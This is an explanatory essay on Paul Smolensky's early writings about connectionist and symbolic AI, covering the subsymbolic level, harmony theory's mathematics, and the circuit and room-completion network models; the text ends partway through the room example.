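# Paul Smolensky's early essays on connectionist and symbolic AI (1987–1989)

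## What did the essays ask, and what did they find wrong with symbolic AI?

Paul Smolensky's *Connectionist AI, Symbolic AI, and the Brain* (1987) and the very similar *Connectionist Modeling: Neural Computation / Mental Connections* (1989) are essays on artificial intelligence and the theory of mind. They discuss connectionism, the attempt to build and explain intelligence with networks of very simple processors that loosely resemble nerve cells. Today the approach is usually called neural networks. Most connectionist research of the time dealt with whether such networks could do what minds do. Smolensky asked what exactly it would mean if the approach worked. He answered that the exact laws of thought hold at a level between neurons and symbols, and that rules, concepts and logical inference are approximate descriptions of what networks do at that level.

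Smolensky broke the question into three. How do connectionist systems relate to the brain? How does the connectionist treatment of higher mental processes, such as planning and problem solving, relate to the symbolic approach that had traditionally defined AI and cognitive science? Can connectionist models help explain what the mind's symbol processing is and how it relates to the brain's neural processing? The third question assumes that minds process symbols in some sense, which strongly suggests that he did not want to abolish symbols.

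### The author and the texts

Smolensky was then in the computer science department and the Institute of Cognitive Science at the University of Colorado at Boulder. He had helped found the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) research group at the University of California, San Diego, whose two 1986 volumes made the case for networks to a wide readership. Interest in connectionism grew quickly. In *One AI or Many?*, the mathematician and AI pioneer Seymour Papert (1988) recalled that late in 1985 he would not have believed connectionism was about to spread beyond the technical journals. By the time he wrote, it had reached the *New York Times Book Review*.

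*Artificial Intelligence Review* published the first essay in 1987. The second appeared in *Neural Connections, Mental Computation* (MIT Press, 1989), a volume that Lynn Nadel edited with three colleagues and that grew out of a conference in Tucson in February 1986. John Haugeland reprinted the second essay in his anthology *Mind Design II* (1997). The two texts are nearly identical. In the 1987 essay, Smolensky already explains harmony theory, his account of how a network finds the set of inferences that best fits its input, without equations. According to the publisher's synopsis, two key questions of the 1989 volume are whether connectionist models have enough computational power for complex mental functions and whether they can account for those functions in a way that is realistic about the brain. Smolensky's chapter does not address the first question.

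Smolensky (1988), *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, is a much longer article published between the two essays. It develops the same position into a numbered set of hypotheses and defends it against objections. It also uses the term "subconceptual" for the level that the essays call "subsymbolic".

### What a connectionist network is

A network consists of many simple processors, which connectionists call units. Each unit holds one number, its activation, and influences other units through connections. Each connection has a strength, which is also a number and may be positive or negative. In Smolensky's formulation of 1988, the influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation times the strength of the connection between them. In nearly all networks the receiving unit adds these influences up:

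$$\text{input to unit } j = \sum_i a_i \, w_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from $i$ to $j$. Unit $j$ computes its new activation from the sum with a simple formula. Suppose two units feed a third. The first has an activation of 0.8 and a connection of strength 0.5, so it contributes 0.4. The second has an activation of 1 and a connection of strength −0.3, so it contributes −0.3. The third unit receives a total of 0.1.

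A user sets the activations of a network's input units to numbers that encode a question, such as a few known features of a room. Activation then spreads through the connections, with each unit adjusting to the units that feed it, until the output units hold numbers that encode an answer. There may be hidden units in between, which represent neither the question nor the answer. The network contains no sentences or rules. Its knowledge is in the connection strengths, which act like the program in a conventional computer, so different strengths produce a different output from the same input. In many networks, a learning procedure sets the strengths by presenting sample inputs with the correct outputs and adjusting the strengths until the network performs the task.

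By 1987 researchers had built networks that modelled speech perception, amnesia, the learning of English past tenses from examples and the play of tic-tac-toe, among the twelve cases Smolensky listed. He set aside the question of whether networks were powerful enough for real intelligence, and in the 1988 article he called it "far from clear" that they were. Papert illustrated the doubt with a small network in the PDP volumes that had needed 2,232 rounds of training to learn to tell whether two binary digits differ. A reader could marvel that it learned at all or that it learned so laboriously. In late 2026 the strongest AI systems are neural networks, and they write software, prove hard theorems and converse fluently. Little doubt remains that networks are powerful enough, which was the condition in Smolensky's question, though today's networks are vastly larger than his and have a different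 design.

### The symbolic paradigm

If connectionism succeeded, it would change what Smolensky called the symbolic paradigm, the view that thinking consists of using rules to manipulate symbols that stand for concepts. This view starts from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by their goals, beliefs and concepts. For example, we might say that a woman took her umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued in 1975 for a language of thought, an inner code in which the mind frames its beliefs and goals much as a speaker frames sentences. Smolensky describes the symbolic approach as using this language to formalize folk psychology literally, with rules that are in essence the "laws of thought" that the logician George Boole published in 1854.

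Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, had supplied the link to machinery in *Physical symbol systems* (1980). A physical symbol system is a physical device that can hold and manipulate symbols, and Newell considered the concept the most fundamental contribution that AI and computer science had yet made to cognitive science. His physical symbol system hypothesis is that being such a system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. Smolensky explains general intelligent action as rational behaviour, in which an agent that has a goal, and knows that a certain action will lead to it, selects that action. He explains physical symbol systems as universal computers in physical form, which are machines that can run any program.

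A connectionist can accept the claim that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence. For practical purposes, it means that a conventional computer with the right program could be intelligent, and nothing about networks contradicts that. The claim that symbol systems are necessary applies to every intelligent thing, including people. A thinking network would count against it, unless the network turned out to be a symbol system itself.

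Symbolic AI researchers typically wrote goals, beliefs and knowledge in the programming language Lisp, which combines indivisible items, called atoms, into lists. Each atom stands for an ordinary concept in the field in question. Smolensky gives the example of a rule that might appear in a medical expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge: (IF FEVER THEN (HYPOTHESIZE INFECTION)). A simple program of this kind searches a list of facts about the patient for the atom FEVER. If the atom is there, the program adds the part of the rule after THEN to the list, where it may trigger further rules. The program doesn't represent anything more detailed than the concept FEVER, such as the underlying processes in the patient's body or the doctor's head.

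Smolensky says the paradigm treats this symbolic level as "exact and complete", meaning that someone who knows the symbols and the rules can describe thinking accurately without looking at any lower level. The comparison is with computers, where a Lisp program gives the same results on any machine that runs Lisp properly. A programmer who wonders why the medical system proposed an infection looks at its rules rather than the machine's voltages. If minds are like that, the only question left about neurons is how the nervous system implements a physical symbol system, and the answer doesn't affect the theory of thinking.

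This is a strong reading, and not everyone who worked with symbols held it. In the 1988 article Smolensky limited his target to the position of Newell, Herbert Simon, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, and explicitly excluded formal theories of grammar. But the reading explains a response to connectionism that he said he often heard and seldom saw in print, that networks are interesting because they may show how the brain implements Lisp. If so, the success of networks would mean almost nothing for the theory of mind. He also objected to the opposite impression, which readers could easily get from the connectionist literature, that rules, logic and concepts have no place in cognitive science.

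### Three complaints, and what a defender could answer

Smolensky called the symbolic outlook "the Boolean dream", a name he took from Douglas Hofstadter, and raised three objections to it, one each from neuroscience, psychology and AI. He said he could only caricature them, and he gave each no more than a few lines. The fullest reply of the period came from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They went through the usual reasons for preferring networks and argued that each was an objection either to a feature that symbolic models need not have or to the way current computers implement such models, rather than to the models themselves.

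The complaint from neuroscience is that the symbolic paradigm has given "precious little insight" into how the brain organizes its computations. If the mind were a stack of levels like a computer's, with neurons somewhere near the bottom, then knowing how engineers build symbol systems should have helped neuroscientists. Smolensky judged that it had taught them virtually nothing. A defender can answer that this is a matter of implementation, and Fodor and Pylyshyn offered a test for such cases, which was to ask whether an ordinary computer also has the feature in question at the level of its circuits. They applied the test to a related argument that the brain must work in parallel and so cannot resemble a computer. That argument is based on timing. A neuron takes tens of milliseconds to fire, and a person recognizes a word in well under a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred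 steps in sequence. But the VAX, a common computer of the day, ran serial programs on circuits that were active almost everywhere at once. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that the hundred-step argument excludes only the absurd idea that brains and electronic computers implement their symbols in the same way.

The answer works if the theory of thinking is independent of the theory of its hardware. Smolensky's essays deny that independence, so the answer cannot settle the dispute. In 1988 he admitted that there were also "many serious gaps" between connectionist models and what neuroscientists believed about neurons.

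Psychologists had a different worry, about the detail of human performance. Smolensky granted that symbolic models such as the General Problem Solver, Newell and Simon's program for solving problems step by step, succeed at a coarse grain, but the fine structure seemed to him to need a different approach. Word recognition, for example, is naturally described in terms of perceptual units that are active to varying degrees. Fodor and Pylyshyn denied that symbolic operations have to be all-or-none, so a defender could let symbolic rules vary by degree too. The more traditional answer is that the rules produce the regular part of behaviour, while secondary factors, such as limits of memory or attention, produce the irregular part. But if the timing of responses and the pattern of errors have causes outside the rules, then the rules are complete only for an idealized thinker, and the claim about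 actual people is weaker than "exact and complete".

The defender could instead concede word recognition. Smolensky noted in 1988 that many advocates of the traditional approach were willing to leave low-level processes such as early vision to networks. The remaining disagreement is about reasoning, and a single example from perception does not help Smolensky much there.

The last complaint came from within AI, where symbolic rules and the logic that manipulates them tended to produce rigid and brittle systems. A brittle system does well on the cases its makers foresaw and fails outright on others. For example, a medical program whose only rule is the fever rule can suggest nothing for an infected patient with a normal temperature. Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected the conclusion, but first they stated the contrast fairly. They wrote that people who cannot do a task perfectly still do something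 reasonable, whereas a rule-based program that fails to match the situation to its stored patterns can usually do nothing. Smolensky's remedy was to replace strict rules with soft constraints, which are conditions that other conditions can outweigh.

Smolensky mentions in a parenthesis a possible remedy from within symbolic AI, non-monotonic logic. In ordinary logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, but in a non-monotonic logic it can. A program told that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, then withdraws the conclusion when told that Tweety is a penguin. Smolensky observed that in such logics all the rules essentially work together. That is close to what he wanted from networks, and it suggests that brittleness comes more from applying rules one at a time than from using symbols. Researchers might therefore avoid it by changing the logic and keeping the symbols.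 By 1987 nobody had shown that this would work for common sense in general. The brittleness of existing programs also didn't prove that every symbolic program must be brittle.

Papert argued that Newell and the connectionists were both looking for one universal mechanism of intelligence, and that a common mechanism need not explain the very different things in which it plays a part. An account of how life began in the primeval soup, for example, doesn't explain how a tiger looks. Papert was not neutral, since he and Marvin Minsky had written *Perceptrons* (1969), which many readers took as proof that networks were a dead end, and he admitted to some annoyance at how the new movement had developed. But his objection did not depend on any weakness in networks. It also has some force against Smolensky, who still thought that the exact laws of thought all hold at one level, although he looked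 for them below the level of symbols rather than at it.

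## What did Smolensky put between neurons and symbols?

Smolensky called the level between neurons and symbols the subsymbolic level. He held that the exact laws of thought apply at this level, and he called this view the subsymbolic paradigm. A subsymbolic description treats the mind as a connectionist network. It is more abstract than a description of neurons because it leaves out most of what biologists know about nerve cells. It is also more detailed than a description in terms of concepts, because a single unit in the network usually stands for something smaller than a concept.

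### How close the level is to neurons

Smolensky leaves the precise relation between units and neurons as an open research question and claims only that networks are much closer to nervous systems than symbolic programs are. In the 1988 article, he compares the typical network with the cerebral cortex. Both have a very large number of continuously varying quantities and hold their knowledge in adjustable strengths of interaction. But units have no location, whereas neurons sit in particular places and connect densely to their neighbours. Units also exchange plain numbers, rather than the many types of discrete signal that distant neurons exchange. Smolensky could not say whether a unit's activation corresponds to the voltage across one cell's membrane, that cell's firing rate, or the average firing rate of many cells.

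Smolensky did not think modellers could skip the intermediate level and work directly with neurons. Neuroscientists had plenty of data on how the brain's parts are arranged, but little on how the important quantities change while a person thinks. He compared this to modelling the solar system with ample data on the planets' coloured bands but no knowledge of Newton's laws. For language and problem solving, researchers therefore took the meanings of their units from existing theories of the subject, such as phonetics. Smolensky conceded that the meanings of the units placed his level closer to symbols than to neurons, although its mechanics were closer to neurons. He also allowed that networks might describe the brain only roughly, and said this would still be consistent with his paradigm, which means that findings from neuroscience could do little to refute it.

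### Meaning and manipulation

For Smolensky, perhaps the most fundamental contrast between the paradigms is in what carries meaning. In the medical program with the fever rule, the atom FEVER stands for fever and is also the item the program looks up and matches. In the subsymbolic paradigm, an activation pattern over many units stands for fever, and each of those units also takes part in the patterns for other concepts. The network's laws apply to the units rather than the pattern, and describe how each unit's activation depends on the activations of the units connected to it. Smolensky wrote that in this paradigm "the level of denotation is higher than the level of manipulation".

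This only works with distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern over many units. In a local representation, one unit stands for fever and another for infection, so the laws apply directly to the things that carry meaning, as they do in Lisp. In the 1988 article, Smolensky also argued that the meanings in a symbolic program can be simple because its operations can be as complicated as the programmer likes. Units can do little more than add and adjust numbers, so the complexity has to go into the patterns. He thought that a network with one unit per word might explain how fast people name words, but could not answer questions or judge grammar.

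Smolensky illustrates distributed representation with a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs. The network encodes the word "go" as a large pattern over fine phonetic features, one of which is roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness. The degree of similarity between such patterns largely determines how the network generalizes to new verbs.

If the laws govern single activations, there may be no complete set of laws for concepts. How the pattern for fever affects the pattern for infection has to be worked out from the units, and the result is usually only an approximation. That is why Smolensky denied that the lower level is "merely implementation", the charge that Fodor and Pylyshyn would press against connectionism. An exchange over a related network model of memory had already raised the issue. The psychologist Donald Broadbent granted that memories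 are probably distributed, but placed this fact at the implementational level, the lowest of the vision scientist David Marr's three levels. He held that psychology is properly concerned with the highest level, which specifies the problem a system solves. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, answered that their model belonged to Marr's middle level, which specifies the procedure.

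Smolensky also had to account for the fact that ordinary computers routinely simulated networks. He answered that the symbols in such a simulation stand for activations and connection strengths. The simulation is therefore a symbolic program in form, but the symbolic paradigm needs programs whose symbols stand for the concepts people think with, such as fever.

### Inference, learning and memory

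The state of a network consists of numbers that change continuously, so its laws are differential equations, which give the rate at which each number changes. One kind of equation governs activations and the other governs connection strengths. Simple textbook versions are:

$$\frac{da_j}{dt} = -a_j + f\Big(\sum_i a_i w_{ij}\Big) \qquad\qquad \frac{dw_{ij}}{dt} = \eta\, a_i a_j$$

In the first equation, the activation of unit $j$ moves towards a value given by some function $f$ of its total input, and stops changing when it gets there. In the second, the connection between two units grows stronger while both are active, at a rate set by the small number $\eta$. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed this principle for the brain in 1949.

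Smolensky interpreted the activation equation as a rule of inference and the connection equation as a rule of learning. Connection strengths measure the statistical association between two units' activities, so spreading activation is a form of statistical inference. For example, a negative connection between two units encodes the knowledge that when one is active, the other probably shouldn't be. This is a soft constraint because strong positive input from elsewhere can override it. No soft constraint justifies a conclusion by itself, so the network has to use all of them at once. It does this through relaxation, the process of settling into a state that balances them.

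Smolensky estimated that activations take about 100 milliseconds to change significantly. That is long enough for the network to settle once, using all its knowledge in parallel. Reasoning that lasts several seconds consists of many successive settlings. At that scale thinking looks serial, and a program like the General Problem Solver describes its coarse structure fairly well. He estimated that connection strengths take about a minute to change appreciably. He cited no measurements for these figures, but they explain how one system could look parallel to a psychologist who studies word recognition and serial to one who studies problem solving.

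The difference from a conventional computer is clearest in memory. A computer stores an item at an address and fetches it from there, each in a single basic operation. A network stores a pattern by adjusting its connections, which later fill in the rest of the pattern when part of it reappears. Suppose four units have the activations (1, 1, −1, −1), and the connection between each pair is set to the product of their activations. If the first two units later return to 1 while the others are at 0, the third unit receives 1 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) = −2, which pushes it below zero. The same happens to the fourth, so the network completes the pattern from its first half.

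### How patterns combine

Symbolic programs combine symbols by stringing them together in lists, while connectionist networks combine activation patterns by superposition, adding them unit by unit. Addition loses the order of the items, which became a point of dispute with Fodor and Pylyshyn, but it makes the behaviour of patterns easy to study mathematically. Smolensky used it to ask what laws patterns follow, given the laws for units. In a linear network, where each unit's activation is a weighted sum of its inputs, the patterns obey laws of the same form as the units.

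A network with two input units and two output units is enough to show this. Let the connection strengths be

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

so that the first output is three times the first input plus the second input, and the second output is the first input plus three times the second. Let the pattern $p = (1, 1)$ stand for one concept and $q = (1, -1)$ for another. Neither concept has a unit of its own. The input $p$ produces (4, 4), which is $4p$, and the input $q$ produces (2, −2), which is $2q$. For any mixture of the two,

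$$W(\alpha p + \beta q) = 4\alpha\, p + 2\beta\, q$$

This law about concepts is exact, and it contains no terms for units. The network behaves as if it had one unit for $p$, with a connection of strength 4, and one for $q$, with a connection of strength 2. A different pair of patterns might also have connections between them, but the law would still be a weighted sum, provided neither pattern is a multiple of the other.

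Now suppose that no activation can rise above 5. For the input $p + q$, which is (2, 0), the law for patterns predicts $4p + 2q$, which is (6, 2). But the first output unit stops at 5, so the actual output is (5, 2), which equals $3.5p + 1.5q$. Both concepts are weaker than the law predicts, even though the law is exact for each concept alone. The law for units, which is to add up the inputs and cut off the sum at 5, is still exact. If the input contains half as much of each pattern, no unit reaches the limit and the law for patterns is exact again.

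One could repair the law for patterns by translating them into units, applying the limit and translating back, but the result is just the law for units in another notation. Smolensky's 1988 claim allows for this kind of case, perhaps deliberately. He said that complete and precise descriptions are generally *tractable* only at the lower level, which is weaker than saying that no others exist.

Purely linear networks can compute very little, so most interesting networks are non-linear. Smolensky called nearly all of these quasi-linear, because the non-linear step, such as the limit of 5, comes only after the sum. They store what they learn in the weights of the sum. He concluded that patterns in such networks approximately obey laws like those for units. In a family of successful psychological models, activation spreads between units that each stand for a word or concept. Smolensky could now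 explain these models as approximate descriptions of what distributed patterns do. He referred readers to his chapter in Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) for the details, so he did not say in the essays how good the approximation is.

A linear network spreads its concepts over many units and still has exact laws for them, so the higher level is approximate because of the non-linear step, not distribution alone. Smolensky himself later developed a framework in which units without conceptual meaning compute a class of recursive symbolic functions, which work through a structure by applying themselves to its parts.

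### Physics or computers?

Smolensky compared symbols to the concepts of Newtonian physics. Newton's mechanics describes the flight of a ball very well, but quantum mechanics describes matter more accurately and explains why Newton's laws work where they do. The symbolic paradigm instead compares the mind to a computer running Lisp.

Which analogy is better depends on how thinking departs from the rules. A computer sometimes departs from its program, for instance when it runs out of memory, and the explanation is then in the hardware. Programmers can mostly ignore this because engineers design circuits that push every voltage back to one of two values, so small errors don't accumulate. The computer is the better analogy if the brain has something with the same effect, because departures from the rules should then be occasional breakdowns. Physics is better if departures are a regular part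 of ordinary thinking and a network model predicts when they occur and how large they are. The little network with the limit of 5 behaves like physics, but it's an invented example. For actual minds, Smolensky described the preference for networks as a hunch in 1988 and expected a substantial empirical assessment to be at least a decade away.

The analogy with Newtonian mechanics is loose in one respect that Smolensky didn't discuss. Newtonian mechanics is a unified theory with a few laws, but he said that the symbolic level isn't unified and consists of assorted descriptions, each capturing a different aspect of what networks do. That makes the symbolic level more like a collection of rules of thumb.

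Smolensky used another comparison from physics to explain how the subject changes between levels. A symbolic account of a game-playing program divides it into parts that generate moves and parts that evaluate them, all of which still deal with the game. A subsymbolic account soon turns from the game to numbers that stand for nothing a player would recognize, just as physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. Smolensky (2012) returned to the point in a chapter on Alan Turing, where he objected that reducing a complex procedure to simple verbal steps "conflates meaning with mechanism".

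### People who deliberately follow a rule

The symbolic paradigm seems plainly right when people consult explicit rules one after another. Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, admitted that connectionists had largely ignored such cases. He saw problems with attaching a symbolic rule-follower to a network that handles intuition. It was unclear how the two parts would communicate, how skill would pass from one to the other, or why people would make mistakes in logic. He proposed instead that a single network handles both intuition and rule-following.

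His proposal relies on language. Suppose a medical student has memorized the sentence "if the patient has a fever, suspect an infection". The network represents the sentence as an activation pattern, which its connections store like any other memory. When the student meets a feverish patient, the part of the pattern that represents fever becomes active, and the connections fill in the rest of the sentence. The network then uses its ability to understand language to carry out the instruction, as if a teacher had just spoken it. This creates a new situation, which may call up another rule. The process is serial because people can follow only one verbal instruction at a time.

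Each case also trains connections that lead directly from symptoms to diagnosis. With enough practice, this direct route produces the diagnosis before the slower process has retrieved the first rule. Smolensky suggested that this is why experts lose awareness of the rules they once recited. He hypothesized that patterns that stay stable for about 100 milliseconds determine the contents of consciousness. A rule has to stay active while the student carries it out, but the direct route produces no pattern that lasts as long. In 1988 he weakened the hypothesis, making stability necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

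A network can therefore hold knowledge in two forms. Memorized rules are quick to acquire and mean the same in every context, but the network must apply them one at a time. Intuitive knowledge takes long experience to acquire, works in parallel and depends heavily on what else the same connections store. Smolensky used the second form to explain why young children say "went" correctly and later switch to "goed" or "wented". The connections that produced "went" were adequate for a small vocabulary of mostly irregular verbs. As the child learns many regular verbs, strong new connections push towards "-ed", and the old ones have to change before "went" returns. The traditional explanation, that the child has learned a general rule and applies it too widely, also fits these facts, so the example illustrates his view but doesn't show which explanation is right.

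On this account, a symbolic program describes conscious rule-following well but intuition only roughly. Rule-based models should then fit beginners better than experts, and Smolensky could cite their success with novices solving physics problems. The proposal was only a sketch, because it required networks that could understand and carry out verbal instructions, which he acknowledged nobody could yet build. Neural language models now do this routinely, but following an instruction does not by itself change their connections, and his account of growing expertise requires that change.

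## How could a network that contains no rules behave as if it followed them?

Smolensky's account of the rule-following student was only a sketch, but he also had two small working networks that behave as if they contained rules. One answers questions about an electric circuit in line with Ohm's law. The other completes the description of a room, so that when given an oven, it adds a refrigerator and a toaster. Harmony theory, which the 1989 essay sets out in equations, explains how the networks can do this.

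### From single connections to the best fit

Under Smolensky's principle of "Statistical Connection", the strength of a connection between two units measures the statistical relation between their activities. Its forerunners included Hebb's principle and psychologists' notion of a strength of association between concepts. He thought the principle was basically a tautology in physics, because activity in one unit makes activity in a strongly connected unit likely.

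Each connection is a soft constraint, so its effect depends on which other units are active. Suppose a fever unit sends +2 to an infection unit. If a unit for a vaccination the day before sends −3, the total is −1 and the infection unit stays off, even though the strength of the first connection has not changed.

Smolensky's Best Fit Principle describes what relaxation achieves at the level of the whole network. Given an input, the network produces the set of inferences that together fit the input best, according to the statistics stored in its connections. He admitted that the principle was vague for networks in general, but for the networks of harmony theory he could define "best fit" and prove the principle in an idealized limit.

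### The mathematics of harmony

Harmony theory deals with the completion task. Yes-or-no features describe a situation, and the system, given the values of a few, must fill in the most probable values for the rest. Recognizing a half-hidden letter and inferring a disease from symptoms are both completion tasks.

The system needs probabilities for whole situations, but experience supplies only the frequencies of some patterns within them. Smolensky (1986), in *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems*, illustrated the problem with two features, the first of which is present 80% of the time. Let them be fever and cough. Many assignments of probability agree with the 80%. One could give fever with cough 70% and fever without cough 10%, but nothing observed favours cough. The least presumptuous guess is 40% for each combination with fever and 10% for each without. Information theorists call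 this choosing the distribution with the most missing information, or maximum entropy. In general it leads to the formula

$$\text{prob}(x) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_\alpha \lambda_\alpha f_\alpha(x)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is a complete situation, and $f_\alpha(x)$ is 1 if the situation contains pattern $\alpha$ and 0 if it doesn't. The number $\lambda_\alpha$ is set so that the pattern is as frequent in the formula as in experience. In the example, the only pattern is fever. Each combination with fever is four times as probable as each one without it, so $\lambda$ is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The best completion of an input is the one with the largest sum.

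A network cannot compute this sum directly. A pattern may involve five features, and $f_\alpha$ is 1 only if all five are right, whereas a connection relates just two units. Smolensky's solution was to add an auxiliary variable $y_\alpha$ for each pattern. In the 1986 chapter these variables are the activations of units that he called knowledge atoms. Each atom is on (1) or off (0), and each feature is +1 or −1. The harmony of a state is then

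$$H(x,y) = \sum_\alpha \sigma_\alpha\, y_\alpha \Big(\frac{1}{n_\alpha}\sum_i k_{\alpha i}\, x_i - \kappa\Big)$$

The number $k_{\alpha i}$ is the value that atom $\alpha$ prescribes for feature $i$, or 0 if the atom does not involve that feature. The atom's strength is $\sigma_\alpha$. The fraction is the number of features that agree with the atom minus the number that disagree, divided by $n_\alpha$, the atom's number of connections. The threshold $\kappa$ sets how good the match must be before switching the atom on raises the harmony. The function is quadratic, so it never multiplies more than two variables together. Each product involves one feature and one atom, so a single connection can handle it.

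The two formulas agree when $\kappa$ is close enough to 1, which Smolensky called the perfect matching limit. An atom then adds harmony only if all its features are right. Harmony is highest for a given situation when exactly the atoms whose patterns are present are switched on, and each of them contributes $\sigma_\alpha(1-\kappa)$. If the strengths are positive and make this contribution equal to $\lambda_\alpha$, the state of highest harmony contains the most probable completion. This result is the competence theorem, which specifies the right answer but not how to find it.

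The method for finding it is simulated annealing, which imitates the slow cooling of a liquid into a crystal. Each unit that the input leaves open keeps choosing its value at random, and it chooses 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-I/T}}$$

where $I$ is the harmony that the choice would gain and $T$ is the computational temperature. Suppose switching on an atom would gain 0.25. At a temperature of 4 the atom comes on 52% of the time, little better than a coin toss. At 0.25 the figure is 73%, and at 0.01 it is practically 100%. The early randomness lets the network leave states that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. According to the realizability theorem, if the temperature falls to zero slowly enough, the network ends in a state of highest harmony with a probability that approaches 1. The guarantee requires unlimited time.

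The learnability theorem concerns the strengths of the atoms. An atom's strength rises slightly whenever its pattern appears in the environment. In between, the network runs without input and generates its own situations, and the strength falls by the same amount whenever the pattern appears in one of them. The changes cancel out once the pattern is as common in the generated situations as in the environment. Smolensky proved that the strengths converge to the values that the competence theorem requires, assuming that the patterns are fixed in advance and that the environment sets every feature. He had no comparable theorem for networks that also develop new, more abstract features, and he considered the study of such networks among the most important future developments of the theory.

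The theorems are about networks, and they don't show whether any part of human thinking works by maximizing harmony. Smolensky compared harmony theory to group theory, which physicists can use to express competing theories of elementary particles but not to show which is true.

### A circuit model that obeys Ohm's law

Riley and Smolensky (1984), in *A Parallel Model of Sequential Problem Solving*, applied the theory to a circuit with a battery and two resistors in series. The problem is to work out how the current and the voltage across each resistor change if the resistance of the second resistor rises while the first resistor and the battery's voltage stay the same. The total resistance rises, so the current falls. The voltage across the first resistor therefore falls, and the voltage across the second rises by the same amount.

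A symbolic model would usually solve this with a production system, a set of rules that each have a condition and an action. One rule infers from the two resistances that the total resistance has risen. This satisfies the condition of a second rule, which infers that the current has fallen, and two more rules determine the voltages.

The network has no such chain. It represents changes in seven quantities: the two resistances, the total resistance, the three corresponding voltages and the current. Each quantity has two features, one for whether it changed and one for whether it went up, for a total of 14. Five equations govern the circuit. Three apply Ohm's law, to each resistor and to the whole circuit, and the other two add up the voltages and the resistances. Each equation relates three quantities and permits 13 combinations of "up", "down" and "same". Riley and Smolensky created one atom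 for each permitted combination, 65 in all, and gave every atom a strength of 1.

One atom, for example, represents the case where the current falls, the voltage across the first resistor falls and that resistor's resistance stays the same. It has five connections, because the direction feature is irrelevant for a quantity that hasn't changed. In the simulation $\kappa$ rose to 0.75. At that value, switching the atom on adds 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 to the harmony if all five features agree. If one disagrees, the match is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, and switching the atom on lowers the harmony by 0.15.

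The temperature fell from 4 to 0.25 while each unit updated about 500 times, and the network gave the correct answer in 28 of 30 runs. At first the units changed state at random. When Riley and Smolensky averaged the runs, they found that the unknown quantities settled in the same order as the production system's rules fire: the total resistance first, followed closely by the current and then by the voltages across the first and second resistors.

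This order arises because the quantities given in the problem never fluctuate; nothing in the network specifies it. The total resistance shares an equation with two of these quantities, so the atoms consistent with its correct value receive the steadiest support. Once the total resistance has settled, it acts almost like another given quantity and steadies the current. Smolensky also calculated the network's specific heat, which in physics peaks when a material suddenly becomes more ordered, as when a liquid freezes. The network's specific heat peaked as the total resistance and the current settled. The network seems from outside to be firing a rule when many small random choices become consistent with one another.

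A short proof shows why the network's answers satisfy Ohm's law. The correct answer satisfies all five equations, so it exactly matches five atoms, one per equation, and no answer can match more. At a threshold of 0.75, its harmony is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. An answer that breaks a law matches at most four atoms, so its harmony is at most 1.0. The network must therefore find the correct answer if there is only one and the cooling takes unlimited time.

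Outside these conditions, the network can violate the circuit laws. With limited time, it sometimes stops in a worse state, as it did in two of the 30 runs. If the problem contradicts itself, for instance by stating that the current and the first resistance rise while the voltage across that resistor falls, no state can satisfy every equation. The network should then settle on an answer that violates as few as possible. If the problem leaves out necessary information, several answers tie for the highest harmony, and the network may settle on different ones in different runs. By contrast, a simple rule-based program does nothing when given too little information, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Smolensky concluded that hard laws describe the network's competence, or what it would do under ideal conditions, while soft constraints produce its actual performance.

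Riley and Smolensky derived the network's atoms, which they called "rule nodes", from the equations of electricity, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the laws emerged by themselves. The network contains Ohm's law as a list of permitted cases rather than as a formula, and it learned none of those cases. The sequence of decisions and the sensible treatment of bad problems did emerge, since nobody programmed either one.

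Riley and Smolensky acknowledged that their network handled only one circuit. Even for that one, they had to enter the cases of Ohm's law three times, because the network could not represent the law once and apply it to different resistors. They called the difficulty of manipulating symbols the most serious disadvantage of the approach. They suggested that a production system could coordinate several such networks but would bring its own rigidity. They hoped that this production system would itself turn out to be a network described at a higher level.

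Smolensky also used the model to explain expertise. On one symbolic account, experts merge small rules that they often use together, until a single large rule solves the whole problem. In harmony theory, a practised network satisfies all the constraints in one cooling, while a beginner's network can solve only part of the problem in each cooling. The large rule describes what the expert's network can do, but the network does not have to store it. Smolensky had not yet simulated this process, so the model shows what an expert's network might look like but not that practice produces one.

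### A network that completes rooms

The circuit has exact laws, but knowledge of everyday things mostly doesn't. Symbolic AI represented such knowledge with schemas, which are bundles of expectations about stereotyped objects or situations. A kitchen schema has slots for features such as the size of the room, and default values for slots that the input leaves empty. In *Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models* (1986), Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues argued that earlier versions of schemas were either too rigid or too unwieldy. They built a network that behaves as if it had schemas for rooms.

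They asked two people to imagine an office and to judge whether each of 40 descriptors, such as "oven", "sofa" and "very small", applied to it. They repeated this for living rooms, kitchens, bathrooms and bedrooms until they had 16 descriptions of each type, 80 in all. The network has one unit for each descriptor and none for the types of room. The strength of each connection comes from a version of the Statistical Connection:

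$$w_{ij} = \ln \frac{p(\text{both on})\; p(\text{both off})}{p(\text{only } i \text{ on})\; p(\text{only } j \text{ on})}$$

In an invented example, a stove and a refrigerator are both present in 20% of rooms and both absent in 70%, and each appears without the other in 5%. The fraction is (0.20 × 0.70)/(0.05 × 0.05) = 56, and its natural logarithm, the weight between the two units, is about 4.0. If the two items were independent, the weight would be 0. Each unit also has a constant input, called a bias, which reflects how common its descriptor is. Each item is present in 25% of rooms, so its bias is ln(0.25/0.75), or about −1.1. The refrigerator unit therefore tends to stay off, but a fully active stove unit raises its total input to about 2.9 and turns it on.

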